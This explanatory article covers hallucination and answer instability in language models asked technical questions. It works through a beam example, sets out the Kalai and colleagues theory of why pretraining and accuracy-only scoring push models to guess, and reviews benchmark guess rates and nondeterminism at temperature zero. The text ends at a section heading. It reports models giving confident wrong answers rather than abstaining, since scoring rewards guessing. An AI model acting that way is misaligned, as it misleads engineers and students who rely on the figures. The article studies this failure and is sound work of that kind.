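# Hallucination and reproducibility failures of language models in technical question answering and education

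## What hallucination and reproducibility failure mean for a technical answer

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to a question or instruction (the prompt). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Engineers and engineering students use them for technical questions, such as the force in a truss member, the reactions under a beam, or the clause of a design code that governs a weld. Many of these questions have one right answer, and a model can fail on them in two ways. A hallucination is a plausible but false answer presented as certain. A reproducibility failure occurs when a model gives a materially different answer when asked the same question again under the same conditions. The two often occur together, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

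### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write in this form:

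p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, so in a calculation, a wrong support force in the second line carries over into the bending moment in the fifth. Small risks also add up. Suppose a solution has 20 points where a bad token would spoil the result, and the model picks an acceptable token with probability 0.98 at each. If it never corrects an error, the whole solution is correct with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

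Chance enters when the model picks each token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a function called softmax turns the model's internal scores into probabilities, and a weighted random draw then selects the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random that draw is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. For example, if a model about to write its final number gives 60% to "10", 30% to "5" and 10% to "20" at temperature 1, the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, here "10". The name comes from physics, where, as the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains, a cold system stays in its lowest-energy state and a hot one moves more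 readily to less probable states.

Lowering the temperature favours the most likely token, whether or not it is right. If the model had assigned its 60% probability to "5", a low temperature would have made the wrong answer more reproducible.

Ordinary chatbot users seldom change the temperature setting. In *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025) left ChatGPT at its default temperature, which they give as 0.7, and its answers to identical prompts varied. Programmers have long been able to set the temperature to zero, although the AI company Anthropic warns in its software documentation that results are not fully deterministic even then. Some companies are now removing that option. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, Google ignores any temperature a programmer sends, and its future models will return an error. Anthropic likewise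 tells programmers to leave the setting out in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. To find out whether such a model's answer is stable, users have to ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

### Where definitions differ

As defined above, a hallucination is a false but plausible answer that the model presents as certain. This definition follows Kalai and colleagues, who write of "confident, plausible falsehoods". A model that answers "I don't know" has abstained. If it gives a wrong figure but adds that it is unsure, the error is less dangerous because the reader has been warned.

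Other authors define hallucination differently. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) has one of the widest definitions. It counts any response outside the set of accepted answers, even one that partly overlaps with an accepted answer, and gives logical fallacies their own category. Hope and colleagues use the word almost as broadly, to mean "incorrect or fabricated information". *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark for measuring hallucination, reserves the term for unsupported claims about the real world. It classes other incorrect output, and any wrong answer that the model hedges, as an error. A confident but wrong bending moment is hard to classify under HalluScore's definition, because the model has not hedged but the number is more the result of a calculation than a claim about the world.

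Getting a real thing wrong is also different from making a thing up. *HAD* (2025), which proposes a detailed taxonomy, classes both as factual hallucination but separates contradictions of established knowledge, which include errors of recall and inference, from fabrications, which include names, concepts and objects that do not exist. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mention a common alternative to their own definition, in which a hallucination is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a model that faithfully repeats a mistake from a textbook in its training data is not hallucinating.

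Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, object that the word "hallucination" now covers too many mechanisms to be useful. They study one of them, confabulation, in which a model makes a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulation from consistent errors caused by misconceptions in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning. In a blog post with the same title (2024), their Oxford group, OATML, describes testing for confabulation by asking the question again with another seed.

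A practical argument for the wider usage in engineering is that someone who sizes a beam from a wrong bending moment is in the same danger whether the model invented a formula or misapplied a real one. The objection from Farquhar and colleagues still matters for detection, because asking the question again can expose an arbitrary error but is unlikely to expose a systematic one.

The terms used for reproducibility are not settled either. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of questions about H5N1 bird flu, uses "repeatability" for the similarity of answers to the same prompt submitted 30 times, and "reproducibility" for the similarity of answers to five rewordings of one question. A reproducibility failure as defined above involves repeating the identical question, so it corresponds to low repeatability in that study.

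Judging whether two answers differ "materially" also requires care. "10 kN·m", "10.0 kN·m" and "10,000 N·m" are the same answer written three ways. A change of sign is harder to judge, because −20 kN·m and 20 kN·m may reflect different sign conventions or a mistake. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter, which is why Pinhanez and colleagues chose them.

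### Kinds of technical error

Four kinds of error recur in technical answers. Most of the examples below come from ChatGPT-4o and o1-preview, both released in 2024, so they illustrate these errors but cannot be used to estimate how often current models make them.

The model may invent a fact or a source. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a specific title and year, all of them wrong. In engineering, a model may invent a code clause or a force. Hope and colleagues saw ChatGPT introduce non-existent forces when it analysed trusses.

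A wrong formula or assumption is harder to spot, because everything in the answer is real. Hope and colleagues described a 6 m beam with a roller support A at 2 m and a pinned support B at 6 m, carrying 20 kN/m over the first 2 m. The load lies outside the supports, so the beam tips about A, and B has to hold it down. The correct reactions are 50 kN at A and −10 kN at B. ChatGPT-4o gave 10 kN at A and 30 kN at B, and o1-preview gave the reverse. Both wrong pairs add up to the 40 kN load, so a student who checked only the vertical forces would have accepted them, but the moments do not balance. ChatGPT-4o still gave the right internal forces at a third point, so a grader who looked only at the last line would have missed the error.

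In an arithmetic slip, the method is right but the calculation is wrong. In simple force calculations, ChatGPT-4o split the multiplication by 9.81 into multiplications by 9 and 0.81, and in some trials it made mistakes in the intermediate steps. When the researchers told it to do its calculations in Python, it got every trial right.

Finally, a model may misread a diagram. For example, it may mistake a roller for a pin or attach a load to the wrong joint, and then solve the wrong problem correctly. Hope and colleagues saw the invented forces more often with prompts that included an image than with text-only prompts, which suggests that some apparent inventions begin as misreadings.

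### One beam and three models

In this constructed example, a beam 4 m long rests on a simple support at each end and carries a load of 10 kN at mid-span. What is the greatest bending moment, which an engineer uses to choose a strong enough beam? Each support carries half the load, 5 kN, and mid-span is 2 m from either support, so the moment there is 5 kN × 2 m = 10 kN·m. The general formula is PL/4, where P is the load and L is the span.

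Three models each answer the question in ten runs, where a run is one submission with no access to earlier ones. Model A answers 10 every time. Model B answers 5 every time because it uses PL/8, the formula for a beam clamped at both ends. Model C answers 10 six times, 5 three times and 20 once. It gets 20 by multiplying the 5 kN reaction by the whole span instead of half of it.

Accuracy is the share of runs that give the correct answer. The majority answer is the most common answer across K runs, and agreement is the share of runs that give it, n_maj/K.

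| Model | Answers (kN·m) | Accuracy | Agreement | Majority answer | Majority right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (ten times) | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 10 | Yes |
| B | 5 (ten times) | 0/10 = 0% | 10/10 = 100% | 5 | No |
| C | 10 (six times), 5 (three times), 20 (once) | 6/10 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% | 10 | Yes |

Model B is fully reproducible but always wrong, which is a repeated error. A designer who trusted it would provide for half the real bending moment. Someone who does not know the right answer can still compute agreement, but it is 100% for both models. On a single question, accuracy equals agreement if the majority answer is right and is at most 1 minus agreement if it is wrong. A model with perfect agreement is therefore either right every time or wrong every time, and agreement alone cannot be used to tell which.

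Model C's errors are easier to notice. Its ten answers form 45 possible pairs, and only 18 of those pairs (40%) match. If two students receive answers that differ, they can tell that at least one is wrong, a warning they would not get from Model B.

Pinhanez and colleagues call a model "SURE" of a question when at least nine of ten answers are identical, and they stress that SURE does not mean correct. By their rule, Models A and B are SURE and Model C is not. Classifying the errors by definitions of hallucination gives a different grouping. If Model B states its answer of 5 kN·m without reservation, it hallucinates in the sense used by Kalai and colleagues. It does not confabulate, because its answer never changes, and it has not fabricated anything, because PL/8 is a genuine formula for another beam. Model C's stray answers are much closer to confabulation.

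Two studies of language models distinguish reproducibility from accuracy. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which examines how consistently models extract the structure of a prompt, warns against treating a ranking by reproducibility as a ranking by accuracy. In one pair of models, the more stable model was less accurate. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tests models on exam questions about a method of managing software projects, notes that a model can behave consistently while misreading restrictive wording every time. It measured stability by how much the total score varied over five runs, which can hide changes in individual answers. For example, a model that answers only the first of two questions correctly in one run and only the second in the next scores 50% both times.

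Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often its answers are right, and measuring it takes many questions. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A model's confidence may be a percentage it states or a measured quantity such as agreement. A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and reports 0% confidence has the largest possible error.

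Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between declining to answer and answering wrongly. A model that replied "I don't know" in all ten runs would score 0% on the beam question, the same as Model B, although it would have misled nobody. This kind of scoring is one reason models guess.

### What each kind of study can answer

Mathematical theory starts from assumptions about how developers train and score models. It can explain why false answers arise and how frequent they must be if the assumptions hold, but it cannot predict whether a particular model will answer a question about a particular beam incorrectly. To measure how stable a model's answers are, researchers ask it the same question many times and count how often each answer occurs. This doesn't require an answer key, but without one the experiment cannot distinguish Model A from Model B.

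Benchmarks measure accuracy using fixed sets of problems with known answers. Their scores are only as reliable as those answers, so the strongest benchmarks use a verified key, meaning reference answers that independent solution methods confirm. For *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a set of 200 truss problems, two independent solvers checked each problem before a human reviewed it. A separate part of the benchmark gives the model a student's solution and a question from the student, so it can test for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's mistaken belief.

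A benchmark of only solvable problems cannot show what a model does when no valid answer exists. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) therefore paired 30 valid mechanics problems with versions in which a changed value or assumption made the problem physically impossible. A model should reject an impossible version, either by reporting that it cannot solve the problem or by withholding the answer. Yang and Wang scored rejection separately from solving valid problems, because a model that rejected everything would do well on the impossible half while raising a false alarm on every valid problem.

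Trials in real courses give a model the same homework or exam as students, as Hope and colleagues did with a first-year statics exam. They show how the model would fare by that course's standards, on a fairly small number of problems. Finding out how a wrong answer affects its reader requires studies with student participants, which can measure whether they notice the error and what they go on to learn. Tests of detection methods check whether a signal, such as disagreement between runs or low stated confidence, can identify wrong answers when the user has no answer key. The researchers still need a key to count the errors that the signal catches and the correct answers that it flags by mistake.

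## Theory: why training and scoring produce confident wrong answers

A developer builds a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to be helpful and accurate, and compares versions by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to false answers even when the training text contains no errors. They also argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, so post-training removes fewer of these false answers than it could.

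### Why a good predictor makes errors

The proof links writing a valid text to judging whether a text is valid. Intuitively, a model that cannot tell valid texts from errors will sometimes write errors, and the theorem quantifies this relationship.

Kalai and colleagues split a finite set of plausible texts into V, the valid texts, and E, the errors. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that never produces an error. The pretrained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

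They call the judging task "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid texts from p, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. The model itself serves as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. The share of items it misjudges is err_iiv. Theorem 1 is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

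The factor of 2 arises because half of the test items are valid and half are errors. An error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the judge wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution, those texts make up 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of what it writes also falls below the threshold of 1/|E|. Valid texts below the threshold each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of that 10% must be errors.

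The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and only one right one.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts to which it gives a probability above 1/|E| and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. This is a weak test of calibration because it compares two totals at a single threshold instead of checking every level of confidence. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has δ = 0.

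Pretraining tends to keep δ small. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. If δ were well above zero, the model could reduce its loss just by scaling up or down all the probabilities above the threshold. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards preferred answers) made it less so.

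A constructed example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose that texts about a certain engineer's birthday always give the right date, but none of them were in the training data. With no information about the date, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. The judge is therefore wrong on all the valid examples, which make up half the test, so err_iiv = 1/2. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

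### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) first linked the hallucination rate to facts that occur exactly once in the training data. They considered arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch and where. The Nature paper extends their result to models that answer questions and can abstain.

The argument relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of training facts that appear only once estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. Nothing in the training data depends on the answer to an unseen question, so one can treat that answer as if it were drawn at random after training ended. On such questions,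 the judge therefore does no better on average than a coin toss.

In the authors' example, one birthday fact in five occurs exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose question occurs only once with an answer, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With sr = 20%, |E| = 364 and a million examples, the floor is only 7.7%, less δ. With a billion examples it rises to 18.9%. In the paper's supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to sr, so no proof could raise the floor much further. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely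 support the link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

### Which technical errors the theory fits

Rare technical facts fit the result well. The rated load of a discontinued bracket may appear in only one catalogue, and a soil parameter in only one site report. A model cannot work out either from a general rule. Common constants such as the density of steel are more like national capitals, which models rarely get wrong because they appear so often in training data. Kalai and colleagues do not estimate what share of engineering facts appears only once, so their result suggests where errors should be common but does not give an error rate.

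The once-seen result does not explain invented references because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, publications usually appear many times, in other papers, on authors' web pages and in indexes. Both papers suggest that the cause may be the model itself. A network that has to store many kinds of information is a less reliable record of titles than a database built from the same text. Looking up references in a database would therefore help even if the database contained nothing new.

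The result about facts seen only once in training applies less directly to calculations. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on facts that follow rules, such as 572 < 120,523. Theorem 1 still covers mistakes on such facts, because E can contain any kind of error, but they must have another cause. One possible cause is a poor fit between the model and the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

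A wrong assumption in a derivation is harder to explain with this theory. A model that applies the formula PL/8 to the wrong beam is not short of facts, since the formula is in many textbooks. The preprint also lists errors in the training text and questions that differ from those in the training data as causes, and either could apply here. Its example of an unusual question is whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. An overhanging beam that resembles an ordinary one could mislead a model in a similar way, but the theory does not predict how often.

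Misread diagrams also fit the theory poorly, because rare facts cannot explain errors in reading a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. The five best models succeeded in 96% to 98% of single attempts. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text tasks. The researchers also blame benchmark design, but for a different reason: benchmarks usually measure what a model can do at its best and hide how often it fails on easy tasks.

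### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

False answers originate in pretraining, but post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring discourages this, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Whatever the model's beliefs, some answer always has a better expected score than abstaining. Even a guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

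"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores answers to real users' requests out of ten, but an abstention might earn only 3 or 4 points as an unhelpful reply, while a fair answer containing hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

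A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability c expects

c − (1 − c)L

points from answering. This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L), the threshold t. With L = 3, t is 0.75. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. Under plain accuracy scoring, L is zero, and the model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 points from a guess and nothing from abstaining.

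The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false capacity limit for a lift, where an overestimate is especially dangerous. They propose "open rubrics", which give the model the scoring rule along with the question. India's JEE and GATE exams, which engineering schools use for admissions, already do this by telling candidates in advance that wrong answers lose marks.

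The incentive argument applies when a model can detect that it may be wrong. If Model B in the beam example assigns 99% probability to 5 kN·m, even a penalty of 9 does not favor abstaining, because 99% is above the 0.9 threshold set by that penalty. Penalties can discourage guesses, but a model that is confident in wrong answers also needs better calibration.

### What changed when models knew the penalty

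Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA in February 2026 to see how scoring affects the choice of a safer method. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The model kept its first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. The researchers compared this consistency check with the models' ordinary answers, at first without mentioning any scoring rule.

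The table gives the results as percentages of all questions, with the ordinary answers first and the checked answers second. The shares of wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the score in points per 100 questions when the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 point per error.

| Model | Correct, no stated rule | Wrong, no stated rule | Score with the penalty stated |
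|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 14 → 17 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranked versions by accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the checked version scored higher for all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. The comparison at zero penalty is less like-for-like, because there the model picked the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining.

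Stating the penalty in the prompt also changed the models' ordinary answers, those given without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's ordinary answers scored 18 points per 100 questions when the prompt stated the penalty and 5 when it did not. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 the ordinary answers of all four still scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

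GPT-5-mini shifted strongly in the other direction when instructed to make its best guess because only correct answers earned credit. It declined 1.5% of questions instead of 63.2%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers also rose, to 76.7%.

These results support the claim that accuracy scoring makes a safer method look worse. They are weaker evidence that such scoring caused the models to hallucinate, because the researchers did not train any model under different scoring rules. The questions also tested general knowledge, such as when a Mexican politician held office, so the gains might differ for engineering problems.

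### Does guessing follow capability or design?

If guessing came only from limited ability, the most capable models should guess least. The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and guessing with questions on business, law, health, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. Its "hallucination rate", or guess rate, is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

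In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised the question set, removing questions that had become too easy. The table combines results from its article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the benchmark's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two figures in the row.

| Model | Accuracy | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |
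| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |

The model that answered the most questions correctly also guessed the most. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon reached the same net score, but the Claude model answered 20 percentage points more of the questions correctly and got about 22% wrong, while the Gemini model got only about 2% wrong. OpenAI's newer models are closer to the Claude pattern. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), guess rates in November were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was still second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

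Part of this pattern could come from the measure itself, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer and harder ones left over, and it may give plausible but wrong answers to those more often. That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 4% against 50%. On the older question set in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guess rate of 15% for Argon and an accuracy of 50%, five points below Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had led the benchmark at its launch in November 2025 mainly through accuracy, while hallucination rates stayed high. Within a year, Google had a model that stood out for declining to answer more often.

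Design therefore seems to matter more than capability for how often a model guesses, although the scores do not show which training choices made the difference. A more capable model still has fewer questions on which it must guess or abstain. A model with 20% accuracy and a guess rate of 25% gets 20% of all questions wrong, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some headline scores now take guessing into account. The composite index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. For another index, Artificial Analysis added an option to decline to the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic benchmark. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change established benchmarks rather than add separate hallucination tests.

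### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, have argued that language models will always hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply in their preprint that this is true only of pretrained models that stay calibrated. A system with a calculator and a database of answers could answer the questions they cover, output "I don't know" for everything else and never hallucinate. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the system's output no longer matches the distribution of its training text, so its δ is large. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues add that recognizing its limits may be easier for a small model. A model that cannot process Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with limited ability in the language has to estimate its confidence.

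The preprint also cites theoretical results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, which show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. The calculator-and-database system avoids errors but misses part of the valid range, because it leaves most questions unanswered.

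Errors can also disappear entirely under different assumptions. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, an algorithm sees valid strings from an unknown language, one after another, and has to produce new valid ones. For any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct larger, uncountable collections for which no algorithm can push its error rate below a given level. These results are consistent with Theorem 1, because the algorithm can choose which valid string to produce and does not have to match the frequencies in its training text. That choice is not available when someone asks for the load rating of a particular bracket and needs an answer to that question.

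Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations, but it does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing, and it may not help with a miscalculation. The theory also leaves out errors that depend on unstated context, such as an answer that follows a different edition of a design code from the one the user had in mind. It classifies each response only as correct, wrong or abstained, so it does not account for the size of an error or for useful replies such as a request for a missing dimension.

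Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical weakness, because real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A student who asks for the bending moment in a beam does not add that a wrong answer is three times as bad as a correct one is good. The model has to infer the stakes, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that benchmarks with unstated penalties, chosen to suit each context, could test whether it does.

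## Experiments that ask the same question many times

The theory of hallucination does not predict whether a model will repeat a particular false answer when asked again, so researchers submit one question tens or hundreds of times and compare the replies. The replies can differ even at temperature zero because of the way computers add numbers.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

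Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The rounding error depends on the order of the additions. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded off when it is added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero.

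A language model scores the possible next tokens by adding up long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different scores. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most models, and the results were identical to the last bit. A model normally computes its answers using only repeatable operations like this one. Thinking Machines therefore rejected the popular explanation that the scores vary mainly because GPUs do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish.

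The order of the additions changes because of other users' requests. A server groups incoming requests into batches, and its software splits up the additions according to the batch size. It may divide one long sum among several processor cores when there are few requests, to keep all the cores busy, but leave each sum to a single core when there are many. The batch size depends on how busy the service is, which the person asking cannot see, so the same question can go through slightly different arithmetic a minute later.

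This usually doesn't change the text. If the most likely token has a probability of 90%, it stays the most likely after a tiny change in the scores. But if two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and the model then writes a different word. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the two replies can become increasingly different from that point.

Thinking Machines submitted the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. The model produced 80 different replies of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

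The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but it slows the software. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first corrected version and 42 seconds after some improvement. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. Only the operator of the server can make the change, so students and engineers who use a commercial chatbot cannot.

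In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied the token probabilities from which models generate text. They ran four open models on four types of GPU and processed each test question 50 times, in batches with up to 15 other questions. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly changed between runs, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, and more so in larger batches.

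The cause is softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The scores varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the same change in score moves a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. If only two tokens are possible, raising the score of one by 0.1 takes its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% to only 99.1%. At temperature zero, a shift of a few percentage points changes which token is chosen only when the two leading tokens are nearly level, since a token with 70% stays ahead of one with 30%. Above temperature zero, any such shift slightly changes the odds of drawing each token.

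The effect was about the same size for every model and chip, and for versions of Google's Gemma 3 that differed more than fortyfold in size. Fu and colleagues conclude that when one model is less reproducible than another, the likely reason is that it more often has nearly equally likely options for the next token or that it writes longer answers. Each additional token is another chance to diverge. If each token has a 0.1% chance of switching, a 100-token answer has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing no switch, and a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance.

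### Different wording and different answers

Thinking Machines counted 80 distinct texts but did not report how many of them contradicted each other on a fact. Distinct texts can still agree. For example, both versions of Feynman's birthplace, Queens and New York City, are correct because Queens is part of New York City.

In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) also measured how much wording varied. Nicholson sent each model everyday requests, such as advice on starting a vegetable garden, and repeated each one 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both models from 2024. That is between five and seven different texts per prompt for gpt-4o-mini and two or three for Llama. Small changes to the prompt, such as synonyms,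 raised these ratios to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.27 for Llama. At temperature 0.7, almost every run of either model produced a new text.

The Llama result is puzzling because Nicholson ran that model with a batch size of 1, which should have removed the influence of other requests. One possible cause is caching, in which the software stores its work on a prompt and reuses it later. According to Thinking Machines, this can also change the order of additions. Nicholson's study is small, and its description of the Llama model is inconsistent, so its exact values deserve less weight than the general pattern.

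Nicholson cites a proposal by Atil and colleagues to report separately how often the whole text matches and how often the final answer does. The second rate is the one that matters for reproducibility failure as defined here. Most repeated tests on technical questions measure that rate with replies that are just a single letter or a verdict of true or false.

### When the model itself changes

Someone who repeats a question weeks later may be asking a different model under the same product name. If so, a changed answer is not strictly a reproducibility failure, because the conditions have changed, but the user may not know that. Programmers can often request a dated version, such as gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, instead of a general name that the company can reassign to a newer model.

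Some public services, including DeepSeek's, do not let users fix a model version. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent programming questions to five models in April 2026, including one from DeepSeek. The name "deepseek-chat" officially stood for DeepSeek V3.2 at the time, but the service labelled replies from the same period "deepseek-v4-flash". Churilov concludes that the model may have changed during the run or shortly afterwards.

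A single changed answer is poor evidence that a model has been updated, because an unchanged model can also give different answers to the same question. Comparing many replies from before and after the suspected update gives better evidence. Fu and colleagues mention work by Cai and colleagues (2025) that compares outputs to test whether a provider has substituted a cheaper version of a model for the one it advertises. A published experimental result therefore applies to a particular model at a particular date.

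### GPT-5.1 on physics questions, 100 times each

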